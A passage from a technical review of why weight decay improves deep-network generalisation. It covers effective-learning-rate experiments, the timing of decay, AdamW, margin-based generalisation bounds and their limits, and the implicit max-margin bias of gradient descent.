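This derivation assumes that the norm settles. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, proved that it does if the average of G² changes only slowly. The squared distance from equilibrium is then multiplied by about 1 − 4ηλ at each step. In the example, it takes about 5,000 steps, or 13 epochs, to fall to 37% of its starting value, and momentum of 0.9 makes this roughly ten times faster. The direction of w keeps turning, so the norm can settle long before the network has finished learning. The measurements in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* on ImageNet and on MSCOCO, an object-detection dataset, agreed well with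 the theory. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, also found that the scale-invariant layers of a ResNet-50 turned at the predicted rate on ImageNet. In a smaller network, they found that the weights can drop out of equilibrium late in training, when the learning rate falls faster than the weights can shrink.

### Replacing weight decay with something else

If weight decay helps only through the effective learning rate, anything else that produces the same effective learning rate should help as much. Van Laarhoven tested a simple version of this prediction on CIFAR-10 by varying the learning rate and decay strength together in a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. Test error was roughly constant along the lines where the effective learning rate should be constant in theory. When he rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step, the decay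 strength had almost no effect, except at very large values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one that ran the random-label experiments, ran a more direct test in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and a widened ResNet-32, and tuned the learning rate and decay strength on 5,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, adding weight decay to batch normalisation and augmentation raised the ResNet's accuracy under stochastic gradient descent from 92.95% to 95.14%. This removed 31% of the errors, a larger effect than in the 2016 experiments.

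They then tested which layers the gain came from. Every layer except the last used batch normalisation, so the penalty could restrict the function only in the last layer. On CIFAR-100, applying weight decay to the other layers produced most of the gain, and applying it to the last layer alone made little difference. They also trained a ResNet-32 without weight decay and, after every epoch, rescaled each layer to the norm it had at the same epoch in a run with weight decay. Rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged and copies only the effective learning rate. This closed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between the two runs, and adding weight decay to the last layer closed the rest. In the first layer of a network trained without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten within 50 epochs.

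The other two mechanisms in the paper concern K-FAC, an optimiser that divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature. K-FAC adds a constant, called damping, to the curvature to keep the division stable. In a layer with batch normalisation, the curvature shrinks as 1/‖w‖², where w is the layer's weights. Once the weights grow large, the damping is much larger than the curvature and K-FAC behaves like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

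In networks without batch normalisation, weight decay under K-FAC approximately penalises the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. In ResNet-32, weight decay reduced the squared size of this matrix from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC and from 2,765 to 1,074 under stochastic gradient descent. Input margins did not necessarily grow, because in a ReLU network without bias terms the logits equal the Jacobian times the image and can shrink in proportion to the Jacobian.

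Kosson and colleagues removed weight decay and built optimisers that hold the norm of each unit's weight vector constant and rotate the vector by a set angle per step. Goldblum, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, replaced weight decay with a "norm-bias" penalty proportional to |‖w‖² − μ²|, which pulls the weights towards norm μ instead of zero. They set μ slightly above the norm that ordinary weight decay had produced. The table lists test accuracy in per cent.

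| Network and dataset | No weight decay | Weight decay | Replacement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 (set rotation) | Kosson and colleagues |
| DeiT-tiny (a transformer), ImageNet | 69.3 | 72.1 | 71.3; 72.5 after light tuning (set rotation) | Kosson and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.40 | 94.76 | 94.99 (norm-bias) | Goldblum and colleagues |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 90.78 | 92.26 | 92.46 (norm-bias) | Goldblum and colleagues |
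| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 92.84 | 93.64 | 93.64 (norm-bias) | Goldblum and colleagues |

Both replacements match weight decay or come close. The norm-bias networks had larger weights than the networks trained with weight decay and did at least as well, so small weights do not in themselves explain the benefit. The norm may still matter, because the norm-bias penalty also stops the weights from growing without limit, which is the important effect on the effective-learning-rate account. Goldblum and colleagues averaged ten runs per entry, with standard errors below 0.1 points, so the gains of about 0.2 points over weight decay are probably real but too small to matter much.

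A single retuned learning rate is a weaker substitute for weight decay. In *Layer rotation*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018) measured how far each layer's weights turn from their random starting direction, using cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a perpendicular one. They trained convolutional networks on five image tasks and controlled each layer's rotation directly. All the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, yet test accuracy differed by up to 30 points between rotation settings. The best setting was always the one in which nearly every layer reached a distance of about 1. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not achieve this at any of ten learning rates, because some layers turned much more than others and they stopped turning too early. With weight decay, every layer reached a distance of 1, and test accuracy matched the best directly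 controlled runs. Weight decay thus keeps the layers learning and evens out their pace, which one global learning rate cannot do.

### Early and late weight decay

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on and off partway through training ResNet-18 and All-CNN on CIFAR-10. They trained for 200 epochs, with five runs per setting. If weight decay worked by changing which solution has the lowest regularised loss, it would have to be on at the end of training, when the network settles into its solution.

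Switching weight decay off after about 100 epochs made no measurable difference, and test error for ResNet-18 stayed at about 5%. Switching it on only at epoch 50 gave an error of about 7%, roughly as bad as never using it. Applying weight decay for just 50 epochs raised accuracy, compared with no weight decay, by 1.92 points over epochs 0 to 50, 1.39 points over epochs 25 to 75, and 0.24 points over epochs 50 to 100. Augmentation, by contrast, helped about equally at any stage.

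The learning-rate schedule does not seem to explain why weight decay helped less when it was applied late in training. Golatkar and colleagues lowered the learning rate η by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 50 both η and the shrinkage per step, ηλ, had fallen to about a fifth of their starting values. But the pattern was similar when they held the learning rate constant for 60 epochs at a time. Late weight decay also did change the weights. Networks trained with it ended with a lower weight norm than networks decayed only at the start, but had worse test accuracy.

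Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment and extended it to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and DenseNet-121 on Tiny ImageNet. They traced the result to the weight norm, which grows mainly at the start of training. Early weight decay prevents that growth, and the norm stays low after the decay stops. Late weight decay needs many epochs to undo the growth. They also trained networks without weight decay, rescaling the weights after each epoch to match the norms from each schedule, and the learning curves roughly matched those of the original schedules.

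The two groups differ on how much the effective learning rate explains. Golatkar and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay in epochs 50 to 100 did worse than those trained with it in epochs 0 to 50, despite having a higher effective learning rate for most of training. This fits the rescaling experiments if the effective learning rate matters most early in training. In Golatkar and colleagues' data, its average over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the last 100. They also saw a similar timing pattern in networks without batch normalisation, which is harder to reconcile with the rescaling experiments because the weights in those networks are not scale-invariant.

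Bjorck and colleagues found that most of the growth in weight norm they measured came from gradients that point outwards along the weights. Exactly scale-invariant weights have no such gradients, so the equilibrium derivation only partly describes a real ResNet.

### Equal loss and norm, unequal test error

The mechanism D'Angelo and colleagues propose does not depend on scale invariance. They trained ResNet-18 with the same weight decay at a large and at a small learning rate, then cut the learning rate to the same low value in every run. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same regularised loss, but the networks that started with the large learning rate had clearly lower test error. A low regularised loss is therefore not enough to explain good generalisation.

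Their grid of runs on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, shows how strongly the two settings interact. Each entry is the test error, in per cent, for a running average of the weights.

| Weight decay | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 34 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

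At the smallest learning rate, weight decay had no effect. At 0.01 it cut the error from 25% to 11%, but raising the learning rate to 0.1 or 0.15 without decay cut it to 13%. Weight decay lowered the error from 13% to 9% beyond what retuning a constant learning rate achieved. An experiment that only compared this network with and without weight decay could therefore have found no effect, a small one or a very large one, depending on the learning rate.

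The explanation that D'Angelo and colleagues propose starts from the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, growing weights push the loss towards zero, and the gradient of each image shrinks with it. Random batches then stop producing noise in the updates. Weight decay combined with a large learning rate holds the norm down, so the loss levels off above zero and the noise continues. They conjecture that the network, averaged over this noise, behaves as if it were minimising

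L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

where σ is the scale of the noise and J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, not its pixels. The noise would then act as a hidden regulariser that favours networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

Their measurements support parts of this. A larger product ηλ went with more noise and a smaller ‖J‖. On Tiny ImageNet, settings with the same product gave similar test errors, with the lowest error at a product of about 0.005. The same product sets the angle of rotation in the equilibrium formula, so this finding does not distinguish the noise account from the effective-learning-rate account. The ordering of ‖J‖ across learning rates reversed when they lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, which is evidence against the simple form of the conjecture. They suggest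 that lowering the learning rate changes the noise and therefore the solution, but they have not proved the conjecture.

### Why decoupled decay differs under Adam

The effective learning rate also helps explain why AdamW usually beats Adam with an L2 penalty. With the L2 penalty, a weight whose gradients are typically 0.1 shrinks a hundred times more slowly than one whose gradients are typically 0.001. AdamW's decoupled decay shrinks both by the same proportion.

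Kosson and colleagues showed that, at equilibrium under AdamW, the angle a layer's weights turn per step depends only on the optimiser's settings, so all scale-invariant layers turn at the same rate. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the angle also depends on the size of the gradients, which varies from layer to layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, rotation rates varied across layers by a factor of about 30 under the L2 penalty but were nearly equal under AdamW. AdamW's validation accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points higher, and forcing the layers to turn at equal rates under the L2 penalty roughly closed that gap.

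Bjorck and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's running averages. The penalty's gradient enters the same averages as the loss gradient and can outweigh it. In their language and reinforcement-learning tasks, AdamW performed no better than a well-tuned L2 penalty but was easier to tune. The two explanations are compatible, and both concern how training proceeds rather than how complex the final function is.

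### The low-rank account

A rival explanation, closer to the classical idea of simplicity, is that weight decay helps by lowering the rank of weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. In the simple case of two linear layers in a row, stretching one direction by a factor s requires stretches a and b with ab = s. The penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b = √s, where it equals s. The smallest penalty for the combined matrix is therefore the sum of its stretches, which are called singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a smallest penalty of 4. For a matrix with the same overall size, √10, but only one non-zero singular value, it is 3.16, so weight decay favours matrices that use few directions.

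Yunis (2026) develops a broader form of this view in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. He tracks the singular values and vectors of weight matrices through training, on tasks including image classification, speech recognition and language modelling. He argues that their behaviour connects several phenomena that researchers usually study separately, including memorisation and regularisation.

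Low rank has two problems as an explanation for the test-error gains in image classifiers. First, the calculation above assumes that the size of the weights matters. In scale-invariant layers the penalty can go to zero at any rank, so the regularised loss no longer favours low rank, and weight decay could lower the rank there only by changing the course of training. Second, Goldblum and colleagues added regularisers that push weight matrices towards high or low rank, and those favouring high rank often gave better results. They found no correlation between rank and generalisation in a practical setting. Low rank may well accompany weight decay, but their result is evidence against low rank being the reason test error falls.

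### ImageNet and networks without normalisation

The evidence for the effective-learning-rate account is strongest for convolutional networks with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and weaker on ImageNet. The DeiT-tiny runs suggest that the account also holds on ImageNet. Weight decay improved the result by 2.8 points, and setting the rotation directly recovered 2.0 of those points without tuning and all of them with a little tuning. However, the DeiT-tiny results include only one number per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

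Inception V3 gained more than seven points from weight decay when trained without augmentation, but none of these experiments tested that gain. Weight decay also lowered the network's training accuracy. It could have done this by raising the effective learning rate, which would keep the updates too noisy to fit every image, or by restricting the network through weights that are not scale-invariant. Rescaling the weights of an Inception V3 trained without weight decay to match the scale of one trained with it would help to tell these explanations apart.

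In networks without normalisation, weight decay can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of an unnormalised VGG16 trained with stochastic gradient descent from 83.20% to 84.87%. Goldblum and colleagues found that a multilayer perceptron scored 58.88% without it and 58.95% with it. They also trained a ResNet-20 that replaces batch normalisation with carefully scaled initial weights (Fixup). It scored 10.00%, which is chance, without weight decay and 91.42% with it. Because the network without weight decay had failed to train, the 81-point gain is not evidence about overfitting. Norm-bias also worked on this network, reaching 91.55%.

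The timing pattern of Golatkar and colleagues and the noise account of D'Angelo and colleagues extend to unnormalised networks, but neither group rescaled the weight norms in those networks to isolate the cause, as was done in the experiments with batch normalisation. In unnormalised networks the penalty trades off against the loss, because shrinking all the weights also shrinks the logit margins. To keep the loss low with small weights, the network needs a large margin relative to its weight norm. For very weak decay, there is a proof that the solution with the lowest penalised loss has the largest such margin.

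## The theorem that links margins to test error

A large margin relative to the size of the weights is worth pursuing only if it makes a network more accurate on new images. The main theoretical reason to expect that it does is a theorem by Bartlett and colleagues, which sets an upper limit on the probability that a network misclassifies a new image. This limit falls as the normalised margins of the training images rise.

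### What the theorem states

The theorem measures each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm s, or greatest possible stretch, and by its (2,1)-norm b. The (2,1)-norm is the sum, over the layer's units, of the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights. For a ReLU network with L layers, the spectral complexity is

R = (s₁ × … × s_L) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

The product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify a change to its input. The factor in square brackets grows when a layer's weights are spread across many units. Bartlett and colleagues also let b measure the distance from a fixed reference matrix instead of from zero, which suits residual networks because their layers start out close to copying their input.

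Suppose the training images and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training images, every network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

P(error on a new image) ≤ (share of training images with logit margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖R ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n))

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the training set, W is the largest input or layer width, and Õ omits a constant and some logarithmic factors. If every image has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√n and the complexity term is proportional to BR/(γ√n). Four times as many images would halve this term if R and γ stayed the same.

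Raising the threshold γ shrinks the complexity term but can increase the first term. If 2% of the training images have margins of at most 5 and 10% have margins of at most 10, moving γ from 5 to 10 halves the complexity term but raises the first term from 2% to 10%. The theorem holds for all thresholds at once, so we can pick the best one after training. A network with larger margins across the whole distribution gets a lower limit on test error at every threshold.

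The number of weights does not appear in the theorem, and width enters directly only through a logarithm. In principle, the theorem can therefore give a low limit on test error for a network with 33 weights per training image, provided the norms of its weight matrices are small relative to its margins.

For example, suppose a network has three layers, each with five units whose incoming weight vectors have length 2 and are perpendicular to one another. Each layer then has spectral norm 2 and (2,1)-norm 10. The product of the spectral norms is 8. Each ratio b/s is 5, and 5^(2/3) is about 2.92, so the bracketed sum over the three layers is 8.77 and its 3/2 power is 26.0. The spectral complexity is 8 × 26.0, or about 208.

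Doubling every weight raises the spectral norms to 4 and the (2,1)-norms to 20. The ratios stay at 5, but the product rises to 64 and the complexity to 1,663, eight times its previous value. If the layers have no added constants, the logits and their margins also grow eightfold, so R/γ and the theorem's limit do not change. To improve the limit, a regulariser has to change the relative sizes of the weights within a layer or the function itself. For example, if each layer had only one unit with nonzero weights, and that unit's weight vector had length 2, every ratio would be 1 and the complexity would be 42.

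### How the proof works

The proof counts the meaningfully different networks of a given size. If the count is small, the networks cannot match random labels well, and their training error is a reliable guide to their test error. The proof counts them with a cover, which is a finite list of networks such that every permitted network has outputs within a distance ε of the outputs of some network on the list.

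The proof begins with a single layer. Its outputs on all the training images form a table of numbers, which is a weighted average of simple tables, each showing the effect of one weight with a plus or minus sign. A layer with d inputs and m units has 2dm simple tables. If we draw k of them at random, in proportion to their share of the average, the distance between the mean of the draws and the true table shrinks as 1/√k. About k = b²‖X‖²/ε² draws are enough to get within ε, where b is the norm of the weights and X is the matrix of inputs to the layer. The possible means form a cover, and there are at most (2dm)^k ways to make the draws, so the logarithm of the cover's size is about k ln(2dm). This grows with b² but only logarithmically with the number of weights.

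Next, Bartlett and colleagues extend the cover through the layers. Replacing the first layer by its nearest match on the list introduces an error ε₁. The ReLU cannot enlarge this error, but the next layer can multiply it by up to its spectral norm, and replacing that layer adds another error. In the example with three layers of spectral norm 2, the total error is at most 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃. The sizes of the layers' covers multiply, so their logarithms add. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in the formula for R come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to minimise the sum of these logarithms. The logarithm of the cover's size for the whole network is then at most ‖X‖²R² ln(2W²)/ε².

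The last step turns the cover into a limit on error. The proof uses a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of γ or more, and a straight line in between, so its total is never smaller than the number of mistakes. A change of size ε in the logits changes the margin by at most 2ε and the ramp loss by at most 2ε/γ, so a larger γ allows a coarser cover. Adding up the contributions of covers at all scales with Dudley's entropy integral, a standard formula, limits the Rademacher complexity to roughly ‖X‖R/(γn) times logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues apply the result to a grid of possible norms and margins simultaneously, because a network's norms aren't known before training.

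### Margin distributions of trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues used the theorem mainly to decide what to divide margins by. They define an image's normalised margin as

logit margin ÷ (R‖X‖/n)

and compare the distributions of this quantity across networks. They trained AlexNet by plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, without batch normalisation, weight decay or any adjustment of the learning rate between experiments. Their plots use the sum of the absolute values of the weights in place of the (2,1)-norm. They repeated the experiments with the (2,1)-norm and with the ordinary norm and found a negligible difference.

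As the random-label experiment suggested, normalised margins are smaller when the task is harder. On MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, margins were much larger than on CIFAR-10 across the whole distribution. With random labels, MNIST margins were smaller than those on CIFAR-10 with true labels and slightly smaller than those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Replacing the CIFAR-10 images with random noise that had the same average and correlations gave smaller margins still.

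The normalised margins for CIFAR-100 were almost as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn a good deal about the classes of CIFAR-100 and nothing about random ones. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error they observed on CIFAR-100, but the comparison suggests that normalised margins rank tasks only roughly.

During training, the product of the spectral norms was closely correlated with the generalisation gap, unlike the ordinary norm of the weights. However, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin gave a curve that declined. The distribution of normalised margins, plotted after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 epochs, stabilised while the weights continued to grow.

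A small experiment connects these margins to the input margin. The researchers added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, and the predicted label changed in 5.86% of cases. The same amount of noise changed the label in only 0.04% of cases for images with large margins. So within one network, images with larger logit margins tended to be further from a change of class, at least in random directions.

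### The weight decay experiment and the open question

In the experiment most relevant to regularisation, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with weight decay coefficients of 0, 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001, and plotted the four distributions of normalised margins together. They reported that the distributions did not improve "in any visible way", which they saw as consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that regularisation improves test error only slightly.

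The formula for R helps explain the result. Weight decay shrinks all the weights in proportion, which cannot change the normalised margins. It can raise them only indirectly, by changing the loss gradient.

The experiment is also a weak test of weight decay. At a step size of 0.01, the strongest decay removes about one part in a million of each weight per step. Assuming batches of 128 images, this adds up to about 6% over 160 epochs. The settings used earlier to illustrate equilibrium shrink the weights 50 times as fast. At the same step size of 0.01, D'Angelo and colleagues saw test error fall at coefficients ten to a hundred times as large as the strongest that Bartlett and colleagues tried. Their AlexNet also had no batch normalisation, so weight decay could not help by raising the effective learning rate of scale-invariant weights. The plot is good evidence that weak decay leaves margins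 unchanged in such a network, but it doesn't test decay at the strengths that matter most in practice.

The result led Bartlett and colleagues to the open question of how "to design regularization that improves margins". At the end of the paper, they note that researchers had already developed margin-maximising regularisers for boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers in a weighted vote, and they ask whether something similar could work for neural networks.

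### From a limit on error to a regulariser

The question is attractive because the theorem seems to imply that better margins bring lower test error. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives a common version of this reasoning. The generalisation gap is at most a ratio of spectral complexity to margin, weight decay or a penalty on spectral norms can reduce the complexity, and training is a search for a good trade-off between complexity and margin.

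The theorem gives only an upper limit on test error, and lowering that limit need not lower the error itself. A regulariser could double every normalised margin and leave test error unchanged, or even raise it, without contradicting the theorem. The ratio of complexity to margin in the limit can also stay the same when the complexity falls, because the margin may fall with it.

How far the limit lies above the true error therefore matters a great deal. In the version of the theorem that fixes the norms in advance, the complexity term is

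72 × ‖X‖R × ln(2W) × ln(n) / (γn)

For the three-layer example with R = 208, applied to 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, scaled to length 1, ‖X‖ is 224 and the term is about 6,300/γ. To limit the error to less than 100%, γ would have to be greater than 6,300. But a network with spectral norms of 2 in each of three layers turns an image of length 1 into logits of total length at most 8, so no margin can exceed 8√2, or 11.3. Even at that margin, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of error is about 560, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Halving the complexity would lower the limit to about 280, which is still uninformative. With these norms and this margin, the limit would fall below 1 only with more than 80 billion training images.

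A limit this loose could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error. The margin distributions are some evidence that it does, since harder tasks gave smaller margins. However, these comparisons changed only the data, so they do not test whether the limit also tracks the error when a regulariser changes the training on the same data.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that part of their complexity measure is unavoidable. The set of single-output ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms that multiply to at most r has Rademacher complexity of at least a constant times ‖X‖r/n. The printed theorem omits the division by n, which the paper's own definition of Rademacher complexity requires. The proof shows that such networks can reproduce any linear function up to a certain size. The first layer computes a weighted sum z and its negative,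 the ReLUs keep the positive part of each, and the last layer subtracts one from the other to restore z. These linear functions can match random labels to a known degree, so the networks can match them at least as well.

This lower bound includes the product of the spectral norms but not the bracketed factor, which is 26 in the example, so a better proof might remove some or all of that factor. The lower bound also describes the capacity of a whole set of networks. The particular network that training finds may be far simpler, so the bound does not imply that its test error is high.

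### Where limits of this type must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such limits at least decrease as the training set grows. They trained networks with five fully connected layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a logit margin of at least 10.

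Test error fell with the number of training images m as m^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as many images, test error would fall to less than a third, while the bound would grow more than sixfold. Raising the threshold above 10 did not remove the growth. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the failure depends partly on how the network is trained.

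Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that a better choice of norm cannot fix some failures of this kind. They studied two-sided uniform convergence, the technique used to prove nearly all such bounds. It bounds the largest difference between training error and test error over a set of networks. They applied it to the smallest sensible set, which contains only the networks that training produces.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two classes. Each input has a few informative coordinates and far more that contain only random noise. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step. The learned weights contain the correct signal plus a copy of the noise from every training example.

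An example's score is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so a positive score means a correct answer. A training example scores about 36, of which 4 comes from the signal and 32 from its own noise, which the weights have memorised. A new example's noise was not in the training data, so it contributes almost nothing, and the score is about 4. The classifier still gets nearly all new examples right.

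If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the labels, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is as likely to be drawn as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier fails on the reversed copy of its own training data. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100% between training and test error, even though the true test error is close to zero.

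Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to classify each point by its sphere. Test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the matching place on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were 60,000 of them. They conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training points, which affect the bound but hardly affect test error.

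Nagarajan and Kolter point out that deleting the noise weights in the linear example leaves a classifier with small test error and few weights, for which ordinary bounds work well. The deletion lowers the training margin from 36 to 4 and the length of the weight vector from 6√m to 2√m, where m is the number of training examples, so the normalised margin falls from 6/√m to 2/√m. The classifier that has memorised noise therefore has three times the normalised margin but is no more accurate. In this example, a regulariser that maximised the margin would push the weights towards memorising the noise.

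These results do not apply to a one-sided bound, which would restrict only how far test error can exceed training error, although existing techniques do not readily give one. The networks had no explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with weight decay. Their examples show that a large normalised margin is not a reliable sign of low test error in general, but do not rule out a regulariser that improves both on real images.

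### Tighter bounds since 2025

The product of spectral norms is a large part of the problem, and later work has tried to replace it. With 20 layers of spectral norm 2, the product is over a million, even if the network stretches no real image by nearly that much. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives rates exponentially tighter than those of norm-product bounds, and keeps more detailed information about the features the trained network computes.

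Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use low rank instead. For a network of width W and depth L whose weight matrices have rank r, their bound requires a number of training examples proportional to WrL², up to logarithmic factors. Counting all the weights would give W²L². With a width of 1,000, a depth of 5 and a rank of 10, the requirement falls from 25 million to 250,000, which is still more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

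Their argument gives weight decay a possible role. The earlier calculation for two linear layers extends to L layers, where the smallest weight-decay penalty depends on the sum of the combined matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With ten layers, singular values of 3 and 1 give a sum of 3^0.2 + 1^0.2 = 2.25, while a single singular value of √10 gives 1.26. As depth increases, the sum approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. However, this result is for linear networks, and Goldblum and colleagues found no link between low rank and better test error in their experiments.

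Margins play a smaller part in this bound. Ledent and colleagues let the user choose an index p between 0 and 2 for each layer after training. At p = 0 the bound counts the effective number of weights, and at higher values it depends more on norms. The margin γ enters the main term as γ^(−p/(p+2)). Doubling the margins therefore reduces that term by at most 29%, at p = 2, whereas it halves the complexity term in the 2017 theorem. At p = 0 the margin matters only through logarithms. A bound that gains more from low rank thus gives less reason to enlarge margins. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimised.

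*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) tests how loose norm-based bounds are by computing one for two trained networks. The bound, from Galanti and colleagues (2023), differs from the 2017 theorem but also measures complexity by weight norms. The table compares it with the actual test error and with the best of the new bounds in *Bound to Disagree*.

| Network and dataset | Test error (%) | Norm-based bound (%) | Best bound by Bazinet and colleagues (%) |
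|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.50 | 3.14 × 10⁸ | 1.79 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.84 | 3.80 × 10²¹ | 17.36 |

Bazinet and colleagues obtained their figures by a different method. They train a second network, the surrogate, whose error they can bound by other means. For the figures in the table, they train the surrogate on a random part of the training set and test it on the rest. They then measure how often the surrogate and the original network disagree on images that neither used in training. The two error rates cannot differ by more than this disagreement rate. If the surrogate's error is at most 10% and the two networks disagree on at most 7% of images, the original's error is at most 17%.

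These bounds are close enough to the true test error to be informative, but they contain no margin or weight norm. They guarantee that a particular network is accurate without explaining why, so they are no help in designing a regulariser. The bounds that contain margins are too loose to predict test error, so the case for enlarging margins has to rest on experiments.

The 2017 theorem also takes the margins of a trained network as given. Bartlett and colleagues note that their analysis does not show that stochastic gradient descent finds networks with large margins. Without weight decay, the cross-entropy loss keeps the weights growing, and how the normalised margins change depends on the direction of that growth.

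## Theorems on the margins that training produces

Scaling up a network's weights does not change its normalised margins, so the margins can improve during training only if the weights also change direction. Since 2017, researchers have proved, first for linear classifiers and then for many kinds of network, that training moves the weights towards directions with larger margins even when the loss contains no penalty.

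### A linear classifier with two training examples

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels perfectly. Two training points are enough to show how it happens. If we multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, a classifier with weights w is right about a point x when w·x is positive. Suppose the two signed points are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The margin on a point is w·x, and the normalised margin is w·x divided by the length of w.

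Suppose that each point's loss is e^(−margin), which the two-class cross-entropy loss approaches once margins are large. A gradient step then adds each point to w in proportion to its loss. Training starts from w = 0, where both losses are 1, so the first step goes along (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2). In that direction the normalised margins are 0.447 and 1.789. The point (1, 0) now has the smaller margin and therefore the larger loss, so the following steps weight it more heavily. As a result, w turns towards (2, 1), the direction with the largest smallest margin, where both normalised margins are 0.894.

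With very small steps, the weights follow an exact formula, in which t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

w(t) = (ln(1 + t), ½ ln(1 + 4t))

| Training time t | Loss | Smallest normalised margin | Distance from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after the start | 2 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.791 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.857 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.876 | 0.018 |
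| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.885 | 0.009 |

The loss falls quickly, but squaring the training time only halves the remaining distance from the maximum margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that this is typical, with the loss shrinking as 1/t and the distance from the maximum margin as 1/ln t. For almost all separable datasets, the weights w are ŵ ln t plus a remainder that stays bounded, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every point a margin of at least 1. In the example, ŵ = (1, ½). The direction of w therefore approaches that of ŵ as t grows. This holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small learning rate, and a similar theorem covers cross-entropy with more than two classes.

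Earlier, in 2004, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie showed that when a linear classifier is trained with a penalty on the squared weights, the best solution also tends to the direction of maximum margin as the penalty's strength tends to zero. For linear classifiers, then, a very weak penalty and no penalty lead to the same direction.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%. That is 20 fewer errors in 10,000 images, which could easily be chance. These results are consistent with slowly growing margins, but for this run they report only weight norms, losses and errors, not margins.

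In the same run, the validation loss more than doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Growing weights make the network more confident, which raises the loss on the images it misclassifies. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a worse classifier.

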